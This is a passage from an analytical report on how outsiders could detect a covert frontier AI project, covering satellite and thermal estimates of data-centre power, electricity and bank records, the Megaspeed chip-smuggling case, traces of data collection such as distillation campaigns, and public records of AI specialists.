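This overhead covers other IT equipment and the rest of the server, including memory and networking. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. At that rate, a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power, and a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 57,000 such chips.

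Photographs of a finished building don't show which chips are inside. Unless the company has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of what the owner has bought, allowing three months between sale and installation. Epoch AI therefore needs to know who owns a site before it can estimate the site's compute this way. That is rarely a problem for Google or Microsoft sites, but it would be for a building whose owner is unknown.

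Finally, the analysts check the result against documents. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need air-quality permits, which list the number of generators and their capacity. Owners have often installed enough generators to cover the site's peak power, though the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI compared six estimates that ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147.

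### How accurate and complete the map is

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the figure from Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. But it had tuned the model on the reference data, so those figures probably overstate the model's accuracy on a new site. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is a safer guide.

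Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because they knew roughly what to expect, and the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Cooling equipment also indicates only how much power a site could use. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

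The map initially covered about 15% of the world's AI compute. 404 Media reported the figure correctly, but some later coverage reversed it. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, described the 15% as belonging to a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities, when the map was missing the other 85%. By 3 December 2026 the map covered 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It now includes 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

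Epoch AI focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and it knows that it has missed many data centres below 100 megawatts, so the missing 54% does not measure concealment. The 46% also does not show how likely a search would be to find a covert site, because owners or journalists had publicised many of the mapped sites before anyone examined a photograph.

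FAS judges that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, since the buildings may be too generic to recognise. Its study of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, includes an image from May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. The image shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Without the announcement, an observer would have had little reason to pick out this building site from any other.

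Once analysts knew the location, they could check the company's statements. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders had not yet finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. FAS concludes that satellites are better at tracking construction than operation, because few large features change after a site opens. Images taken before the roof goes on can even reveal the planned rows of server racks.

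### Horinger: measuring a site in China

American permits and company disclosures make Epoch AI's work easier. The same work would be harder in China, where fewer such documents are available to outsiders and there are many candidate sites. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024.

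*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a large Huawei data center campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no discernible cooling equipment. Roofs in the South zone held many more cooling units. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

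That left four buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West. The cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 megawatts. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes the picture. From these and other clues, Cottier and Bye judged that three of the buildings were running, and they expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

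They then estimated which chips Huawei could have installed, using its sales over time and a four-month delay between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C performs about 0.76 times as many operations as an H100, so the 910Cs alone supply roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. The site's total is 81,000, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, Cottier and Bye calculated that the site would have used 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible. However, the check relies on the same sales estimates as the chip count, so it cannot reveal an error in them.

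The study shows that outsiders can measure a large Chinese site without the owner's help, although the top of the estimated interval is about four times the bottom. It is weaker evidence that they could discover such a site, because Cottier and Bye relied on documents Huawei had published about the campus to conclude that much of it was for AI. Those documents mentioned the campus's use of "hypernode" servers, which are designed mainly for large AI models.

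The power a site needs also depends heavily on its type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of operating IT power for the site's 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee and the known site with the most compute, has 946 megawatts for about 1.1 million. At these rates, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts with Huawei's chips but only 85 megawatts with those in Colossus 2. A covert project that had to rely on Huawei would therefore be considerably easier to see. But an observer who measured 100 megawatts of IT power at an unidentified site could not tell whether it held 48,000 H100-equivalents or 118,000.

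### The size at which satellites start to fail

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to identify data centres in satellite images, is the main public test of how small a site satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

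Four misses are too few to show that small sites can't be detected. A classifier that found half of all such sites would miss all four about one time in sixteen. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites Clymer tested. If there were only ten, a classifier that found 75% of large sites would have about a 6% chance of finding them all.

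They also do not give a false-positive rate. Covert sites are so rare that the usefulness of a nationwide search would depend heavily on that rate.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10-megawatt threshold with a separate argument about cooling equipment. The table summarises their analysis of sites that nobody is trying to hide. They assume 1,000 H100-equivalents need about 1 megawatt, which is roughly right for H100s but not for Huawei's chips.

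| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | From satellites and aircraft | In electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | Detectable | Very large steady load, similar to heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly detectable | Noticeable, but similar to factories and large campuses |
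| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to distinguish from hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Similar to many mid-size commercial customers |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | No distinctive feature | One of millions of similar customers |

Data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents are much harder to detect because they use a different type of cooling. Large cooling towers and their associated plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller data centres use the same equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and uses a kind of cooling unit found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

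A 10-megawatt site also stands out because it needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling towers, which normally serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cooling tower at a small building is not decisive evidence, though, because 3% of a million small buildings is still 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten partly answer this objection by noting that a data centre's towers form tall arrays on the ground, unlike the small rooftop units on most other buildings.

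Some sites well above 10 megawatts have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI notes that this is true of Amazon's standard data centres, though one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. For now, the cooling method can miss a large site even when the owner isn't trying to hide it.

The size threshold is a limit on power, so more efficient chips increase the amount of computing that fits below it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, a cluster that needed 10 megawatts could be replaced three years later by one that did the same work with about 2.4 megawatts. The site would then fall below the range in which Clymer's classifier succeeded, even if frontier projects still needed as much compute.

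### Aircraft and thermal cameras

Drones and aeroplanes can photograph a building from the side and resolve details a few centimetres across. This helps analysts identify equipment they have already found, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to add little to a search for small sites, because the outside of the building is no more distinctive from close up. Unlike satellites, aircraft need access to the airspace, which the government hiding a project can refuse.

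Thermal cameras can help establish whether a data centre is operating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre might stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, while most buildings warm and cool. Drone images have helped Epoch AI determine when sites began operating. In March 2026, a thermal review by the monitoring company SynMax found that a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland campus was not operating, although its reported start date was October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* notes that the building's rooftop cooling was already in place, so counting cooling units alone would have been misleading.

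Satellite thermal images have been much coarser than ordinary photographs. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which FAS thinks is probably enough to show useful features of data centres. That is still more than ten times coarser than the images Epoch AI uses to count fans. Nobody has published a test of how well such images distinguish data centres from other hot buildings.

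Photographs are of little use for underground sites, but observers can measure vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, because someone has to place the sensors near the site. Scher and Thiergart add that the measurements may not distinguish an underground data centre from other underground construction.

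### What electricity records reveal

A utility records how much electricity each large customer uses and when. Demand from an office or shop rises in the morning and falls at night, while a data centre's demand is high and much steadier. An analyst with the records can therefore search for customers whose consumption barely changes over the day. The main difficulty is getting the records, since a foreign government would need either the utility's cooperation or a way into its systems.

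Many innocent customers have a similar pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and large hospitals. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match. US officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is enough for a data centre with tens of thousands of H100s.

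Ordinary data centres also make a covert one harder to identify by its power use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese and private corporate sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. A search for a steady 10-megawatt load would therefore find many hundreds of data centres, in addition to any smelters or mines.

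Electricity companies also learn about large sites before they open, because the owner has to request a connection. In the United States these requests are hard for outsiders to find. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that there is no public list of planned data centres like the one for planned power plants. Developers often apply through holding companies with uninformative names, such as Wildcat LLC, which Meta used.

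When a utility does publish details, they can make satellite images more useful. In July 2024 the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, released a satellite image marked with the substations for xAI's first Colossus data centre, including one planned for 150 megawatts. A later image showed another substation of about the same size. FAS inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched a statement by the utility.

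Utility records omit electricity that a site generates for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with its own supply could escape power monitoring at any size, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly generate a substantial amount of electricity. But generators can be visible. In 2025, campaigners in Memphis counted 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane, when the company had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

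Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with images because they regard the two as independent. The sources are largely independent in which sites they miss, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power. Their false alarms are less independent, since a cryptocurrency mine would look suspicious in both.

### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

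All the thresholds so far assume that the owner is not deliberately suppressing or disguising signatures. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

Doubts about detecting a hidden site rest more on missing evidence than on any known success at hiding one. The public tests used sites that were not disguised. Subtracting traced chips from total production leaves enough unexplained chips for many sites of this size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find some of these sites by combining methods, but the public can't judge how well that works. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence that no site existed.

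Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on a single public study, Clymer's. They argue that one study is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but that it doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones, which more effort or secret capabilities might find. They call the effect of active concealment highly uncertain. They consider only technical feasibility, not the legal and political obstacles to obtaining a utility's records or flying over another country.

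Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic, mainly because developers can spread a training run over several sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster that size. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips without any site reaching 10 megawatts.

But twenty sites would also give observers twenty chances to find the project. If each site had an independent 10% chance of detection, observers would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of finding at least one. With a 2% chance for each site, it would be 33%. Nobody knows the real figure for a hidden 6-megawatt site, and the chances may not be independent, because a method that fails at one site may fail at all of them for the same reason. Still, a project split across hard-to-find sites is easier to detect than any single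 one of them, particularly if one discovery leads investigators to the others.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six main verification methods, three of which rely on people, and includes satellite images among the less robust supplements. That ranking seems reasonable for small or hidden sites, but evidence from Epoch AI suggests that images can be much more useful for undisguised sites of 100 megawatts or more.

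### Who is using the building

An accurate estimate of a site's power may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures for the Nebraska site, including 237 megawatts of IT power and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. It lists the user as Google DeepMind, but marks this as "speculative". Such uncertainty is common because AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from cloud companies, and the parties often keep the arrangements for particular sites secret.

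Researchers disagree somewhat over whether images can establish that a data centre is used for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought they probably could not, citing an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to other work. Cottier and Bye's treatment of the North zone at Horinger suggests a partial answer. Sparse cooling is good evidence that a building does not hold many advanced AI chips, but dense cooling is weaker evidence that it does, because other computers that use a lot of power need it too.

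A building used to train a secret model looks the same from outside as one used to answer the public's questions with an existing model, because both can contain the same chips and cooling equipment. Satellite images of a declared commercial data centre would therefore give no reason to suspect a covert project inside it.

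## Payments, contracts and data collection

Financial and commercial records can sometimes show who is paying for a data centre, which a photograph cannot. A covert project has to buy chips, build or rent premises, pay staff and obtain data, and most of these transactions leave a record with a bank, a supplier or a public office. Nearly all of those records are private, so an outside government depends on record holders to report something odd, on its own power to demand documents, or on whatever buyers have to publish.

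### How a bank reports a suspicious payment

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report if it has reason to suspect that a payment involves the proceeds of crime, has no apparent lawful purpose, or helps someone commit a crime such as evading export controls. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Law enforcement agencies can then ask the bank for the supporting documents, which it must keep for five years. The law firm Steptoe notes that a bank can file because a payment matches the published warning signs, even if it has identified no violation.

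How much a bank can see depends on how the buyer pays. Under a letter of credit, the bank promises to pay the seller once documents show that the goods have shipped. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* lists the papers a bank may handle in such a deal, including export documents and the customer's end-use certificate. If the buyer wires money against an invoice, the bank may see little more than the two parties, the amount and a short description.

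FinCEN and BIS have issued three joint alerts telling banks what to look for. The first two, in June 2022 and May 2023, concerned exports to Russia. The third, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), covers the rest of the world. In it, the agencies ask banks to include the phrase "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" in any report about suspected evasion, so that investigators can find those reports. BIS uses the reports in its investigations and expected the new phrase to lead to more additions to the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

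Most of the warning signs in the 2023 notice concern goods and the companies that handle them. Examples include a product that does not fit the buyer's business, a buyer with almost no web presence, a customer who refuses to name the end user, and a price well above the market rate. The notice lists AI chips among the goods that deserve extra scrutiny. It also says that no single sign is necessarily evidence of wrongdoing.

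In October 2024 BIS reminded banks that they may not finance a shipment they know to be illegal. It did not expect them to check most payments for export violations in real time, and relied more on checks of new customers and reviews of past transactions. Reviewing past transactions can help explain a diversion, but the chips may have moved by then. In May 2025 BIS published warning signs specific to AI chips, aimed mainly at exporters and cloud companies. One sign is a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it is buying.

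One of the few public figures comes from FinCEN, which analysed 333 reports of suspected evasion of export controls on Russia, filed between June 2022 and July 2023 and covering nearly $1 billion in transactions. US institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, so these were fewer than one in 10,000. Banks must keep the reports secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn how many smuggling cases began with one.

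The warning signs fit many innocent companies. A new cloud company might have a basic website, a short trading history and an unusually large chip order, and it might buy through a trading firm because Nvidia does not sell to it directly. Geography also limits the search. Dollar payments between two foreign companies often pass through an account at a US bank, which gives that bank a chance to notice them, but renminbi payments between Chinese companies normally don't. If a state project bought domestic chips through domestic banks, the American reporting system would probably not detect the purchases.

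### What buyers and shippers disclose

Some purchases appear in public documents. For *Covert Compute* (2026), C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. The trade data showed 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. In an earlier, similar search, All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies.

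At $34,000 per chip, $13.4 million buys about 400 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling over roughly the same period. C4ADS acknowledges that it almost certainly understated the trade, because it counted only chips the documents mention explicitly. The 50 shipments are therefore good evidence of smuggling routes but not of the trade's scale.

Chinese public bodies also publish tenders and contracts. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and identifies at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, bought by universities and research institutions. The chips were often a small part of a large order with many products and vendors, and regional resellers with no Nvidia licence often sold them. One state-owned institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. The supplier belonged to a state-linked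 technology group and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

Military buyers publish requests too. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an Emerging Technology Observatory article by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the Chinese military published over three years. In hundreds of them, the military sought advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signals with the help of Chinese language models. In July 2024 a unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

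In a tender, unlike a satellite image or a customs record, the buyer often states what the equipment is for. But a request does not prove delivery, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their documents how many American chips the military uses. The purchases in those documents are also far too small for a frontier project. They became public because the buyer had no strong reason to hide them or did not think anyone would look. A project under orders to stay secret would not advertise for 100,000 chips, so finding no such tender is weak evidence that no project exists.

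McFaul and Bresnick also believe that commercial laboratories, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models. If so, the most important purchases are made through private contracts, which outsiders rarely see, but the Megaspeed case shows what such contracts can contain.

### Megaspeed

The second-largest smuggling allegation that Epoch AI counted involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents it out, including to Chinese customers. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show imports of at least $4.6 billion and around 136,000 units, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation, according to Thairath Online. That is about $34,000 per unit, so the units are probably single chips. C4ADS dates the imports to 2022–2025, but *Caso Nvidia* (Infobae, 2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, attributes the same sum to a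 Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, between December 2024 and December 2025.

The same kind of record that revealed only $13.4 million in diverted shipments revealed $4.6 billion in imports by Megaspeed. The company did not need to disguise these imports because sending the chips to Malaysia or Indonesia was generally legal. Customs data captured the declared part of the chips' journey well but could not show whether there was also an undeclared part.

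Megaspeed's ownership was harder to establish. The company began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese video game company, and took its current name in 2023, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). Thairath Online says it was sold to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by an executive named Alice Huang, and then, in November 2023, to a shell company owned by a Singaporean. But three years later, CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* still described Huang as the controlling shareholder. C4ADS concludes only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

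American officials became suspicious fairly early. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's investigation to 2024 and credits the department's monitoring for chip diversion. It doesn't mention any bank report. Tom's Hardware reports that officials had noticed a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of its disclosed data centres. Neither figure was suspicious alone. Exporters make the same comparison when they check for the May 2025 warning sign, and it requires both a trade record and knowledge of the buildings.

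Site visits strengthened the suspicion. In late 2024 American inspectors in Malaysia reportedly found servers that should have been running still sealed in shipping crates, according to Tom's Hardware. Infobae reports that Indonesian police raided a subsidiary and found server racks without their processors. The missing processors are harder to explain innocently than the crated servers, which might only have been waiting for a building. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

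Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large chip shipments for another eight months. It also includes Nvidia's defence that it had the Commerce Department's permission. The department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, about two years after it began investigating, so the delay came after detection, whatever its cause. House Democrats are asking whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. According to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*, Nvidia says it routinely consults officials, and no congressional inquiry has established improper influence.

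In October 2026, Swan, Haberman and colleagues reported in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that American officials had concluded from surveillance that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia replied that his contact with her was normal for a customer, that Megaspeed had received no sensitive information, and that the company had already investigated and debunked the smuggling claims. In November, news reports described the relationship as an affair. Jensen Huang resigned and returned 11 days later. China called the spying claims groundless, and Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* notes that Reuters could not verify the relationship or her alleged links to the Chinese government. Even if the officials are right about her, that would not show where the chips went.

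Better evidence about the chips came from lenders. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation, describes a Shanghai company that offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The lender's filing gave the rack's serial number, which reporters entered in a public warranty database to find the manufacturer and model. A second company at the same data centre had described another Blackwell server when it borrowed 90 million yuan. Lenders want to know exactly what they can seize if a borrower defaults, so their paperwork identified hardware that could not legally enter China without an American licence.

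Bloomberg also found a customs record showing that the second company received $11 million of goods, described as "storage chassis", by air from Malaysia in May 2025. The record listed the customs code for computing servers and a price of $264,108 per unit, far too much for a storage chassis. Speedmatrix's orders for H100 and H200 servers work out at about $244,000 each. The price and the code can therefore reveal that a shipper has mislabelled goods.

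The Shanghai site has several links to Megaspeed. In 2024, Megaspeed used a rendering of the site when describing its largest data centre to investors, and the company that pledged the rack says it is a Megaspeed service provider. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware there, and the disclosed equipment is a tiny fraction of the 800,000 servers that local media say the site may eventually hold.

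Reuters then obtained internal company records. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) summarises 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion, though that total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The entries show that Speedmatrix ordered 249 of Nvidia's GB300 computing modules for $804 million and 2,362 H100 servers for $578 million. The supplier, Aivres, is a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Another entry is a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia, which is large enough to be visible in satellite images.

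The documents also show that Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, agreed to pay refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both deposits come to roughly $3.4 million per unit, compared with the $3.2 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay for each GB300 module before extra components. If the equipment was similar, Apex was advancing about the full price of the hardware it planned to rent. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry, according to CNA. The United States also blacklisted Apex, but Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

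Even with the company's own records, Reuters could not establish which orders were fulfilled, who used all the computers, or whether any necessary licences existed. Remote rental by Alibaba, which was generally legal at the time, could explain much of the spending and smuggling the missing processors, and both may have happened with different chips.

As of early December 2026, American prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. They had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026) that Singapore had been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. Singapore has charged an associate of Alice Huang with giving a server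 maker false information about a buyer and destination, but the charges do not name Megaspeed.

Megaspeed is the best public indication of how well commercial records would expose a covert frontier project, although no one has shown that it was one. The records revealed a purchase large enough for such a project within about a year or two, but they did not settle attribution, which investigators argued over for another two years.

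### Can banks see the staff?

Chip purchases are easier for a bank to notice than salaries. At $34,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion. If a project also employed 300 researchers at an illustrative average of $500,000 a year, its annual payroll would be $150 million, less than a twentieth of the cost of the chips. That payroll would be split into 300 monthly payments averaging about $42,000. Banks process salaries of that size for surgeons, lawyers and fund managers.

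A foreign buyer of American chips usually pays one of a small number of suppliers by international transfer, and a bank can compare the payment with the shipping documents. A government or company normally pays its employees within its own country, and the payment record need not show what they work on. None of the warning signs listed in the 2023 notice concerns wages.

A payroll can still be informative when investigators are already looking at a particular company. Tom's Hardware describes Megaspeed's Singapore office as nearly empty and its Malaysian premises as a small storefront without engineers. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, the few employees rarely saw the executives, who were mostly based in China. A business that runs tens of thousands of chips needs technicians, so their absence suggested that the chips were going elsewhere or that another company was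 operating them. In Shanghai, by contrast, the company that later pledged the Blackwell rack had advertised for engineers to work on restricted H100 and H200 chips.

Payments to specialists from abroad are a partial exception, because they can cross a border and the recipient may have to disclose them. The best-known cases come from American investigations of China's talent programmes, which offer foreign-based scientists money to work with Chinese institutions. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a contract with a Chinese university for up to $50,000 a month. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal investigators about his role in the Thousand Talents programme and of tax and bank-reporting offences. He had received some of the money in cash and some through a Chinese bank account, and an American bank would not routinely have a record of either.

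The prosecution of Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows the risk of false alarms. Prosecutors charged him in January 2021 over alleged failures to disclose Chinese ties, and dropped the case a year later because they no longer thought they could prove it. Many academics have foreign grants, honorary posts and consulting fees. Payments from China to scientists are much more common than secret projects and usually have innocent explanations.

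Both men were publicly known academics, and investigators could compare what they had told universities and funders with other evidence. A specialist who lives and is paid in the country running the covert project has made no such declarations to a foreign government. Financial monitoring therefore gives a rival state a reasonable chance of noticing a large foreign chip order but very little chance of finding an unknown team from its wages.

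### Traces of data collection

A frontier model also needs data, and outsiders may notice a developer acquiring it. Website logs record each request from a web crawler, a program that copies pages automatically, including the network address it came from. Licensing books, news or images creates contracts with publishers. Labelling contractors, who write example answers or rate a model's responses, know what kind of work they are doing and often who is paying for it.

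Each of these signatures is weak evidence of a covert project. Search engines, archives and many ordinary AI companies also crawl the web, and a site owner sees only the requests to that site. Large collections of web text are available to download, so a developer can train on billions of pages without visiting them. A state may also have extensive data of its own or be able to order domestic companies to hand over theirs. It can have its own employees label the data, so that no contractor has a record. Specialists would still have to do the work, and they might talk about it.

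Moving training data can also leave a trace. Fortune (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the results home. Carrying the drives avoided a network transfer that might have been noticed, but it required named passengers to fly. Journalists made the episode public, and the Malaysian government then began to verify the report.

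Querying a rival's model leaves the richest trace, because the company that runs it can log every question, along with account details, payment methods and network addresses. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can require millions of questions. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories have distilled American models.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which might look like ordinary heavy use. The accounts looked suspicious mainly as a group, because they shared infrastructure and were used to ask similar questions. Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot partly because request metadata matched the public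 profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

This evidence is unusually good compared with that from the other inputs. It arrived early, it concerned model development rather than general computing, and in one case it pointed to particular people. But Anthropic was identifying companies that already had public products and staff with public profiles. Matching metadata to employees is much harder if nobody knows who the employees are. The company whose model the developer queried also holds the evidence, so a government learns of it only if that company shares it.

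A state could also avoid this trace altogether by distilling from open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Developers can download these models and run them on their own computers, where no rival sees the questions. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so using them would somewhat lower the quality of the project's training data. Data collection therefore offers a chance of detecting a well-resourced state's project only if the project chooses a source that keeps records abroad, whereas a need for foreign chips is much harder to avoid.

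## Public records and legal controls on specialists

A salary payment seldom shows what a specialist works on, but specialists leave plenty of other records. Outsiders can read many of these without help from an employer or a bank.

| Trace | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Research topic, co-authors and employer | They appear months after the work, and many engineers never publish |
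| Patents | Inventors, owner and a technical description | Applications usually stay unpublished for 18 months, and governments can keep some secret |
| Public code | What a person is working on, sometimes by the day | Most company code is private |
| Conference attendance | Field, employer and freedom to travel | Organisers rarely publish full attendance lists |
| Job advertisements | Skills, location and timing of an expansion | An employer can recruit through personal contacts, though more slowly |
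| Professional profiles | Education, past employers and moves | People write their own and can leave them out of date |
| Relocation | A new city or country | Specialists often move for ordinary reasons |

Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects published scientific literature systematically as part of its nuclear safeguards work, and he expects the practice to transfer easily to public AI research.

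### Mapping a field

An analyst usually starts with the papers accepted at leading AI conferences, because each one lists its authors and their employers. The analyst then has to work out which papers belong to the same person, which is difficult because many people share a name, particularly when Chinese names appear in Roman letters. The matched papers produce a network of specialists, with a line joining any two who have written a paper together. Regular collaborators form clusters. Profiles and job advertisements add employers, dates and places. Repeating the exercise each year shows who has moved, which clusters have broken up and who no longer appears in the records.

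*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes one such map, which covered 22,400 people who published at 21 leading conferences. About a third of them worked in a different country from the one where they earned their doctorates. Moving abroad is therefore normal in this field and is weak evidence of a secret project by itself. The map's makers also searched LinkedIn for people who reported a doctorate and the relevant skills, but such samples have biases that are hard to correct.

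*Skilled and Mobile* (2021) illustrates the bias. In 2019 its survey team contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at two top conferences, and 524 (17%) completed the survey. Of the 452 whose country of residence was known, 209 lived in the United States and only 21 in China. An analyst who relied on specialists' answers would have learned little about China.

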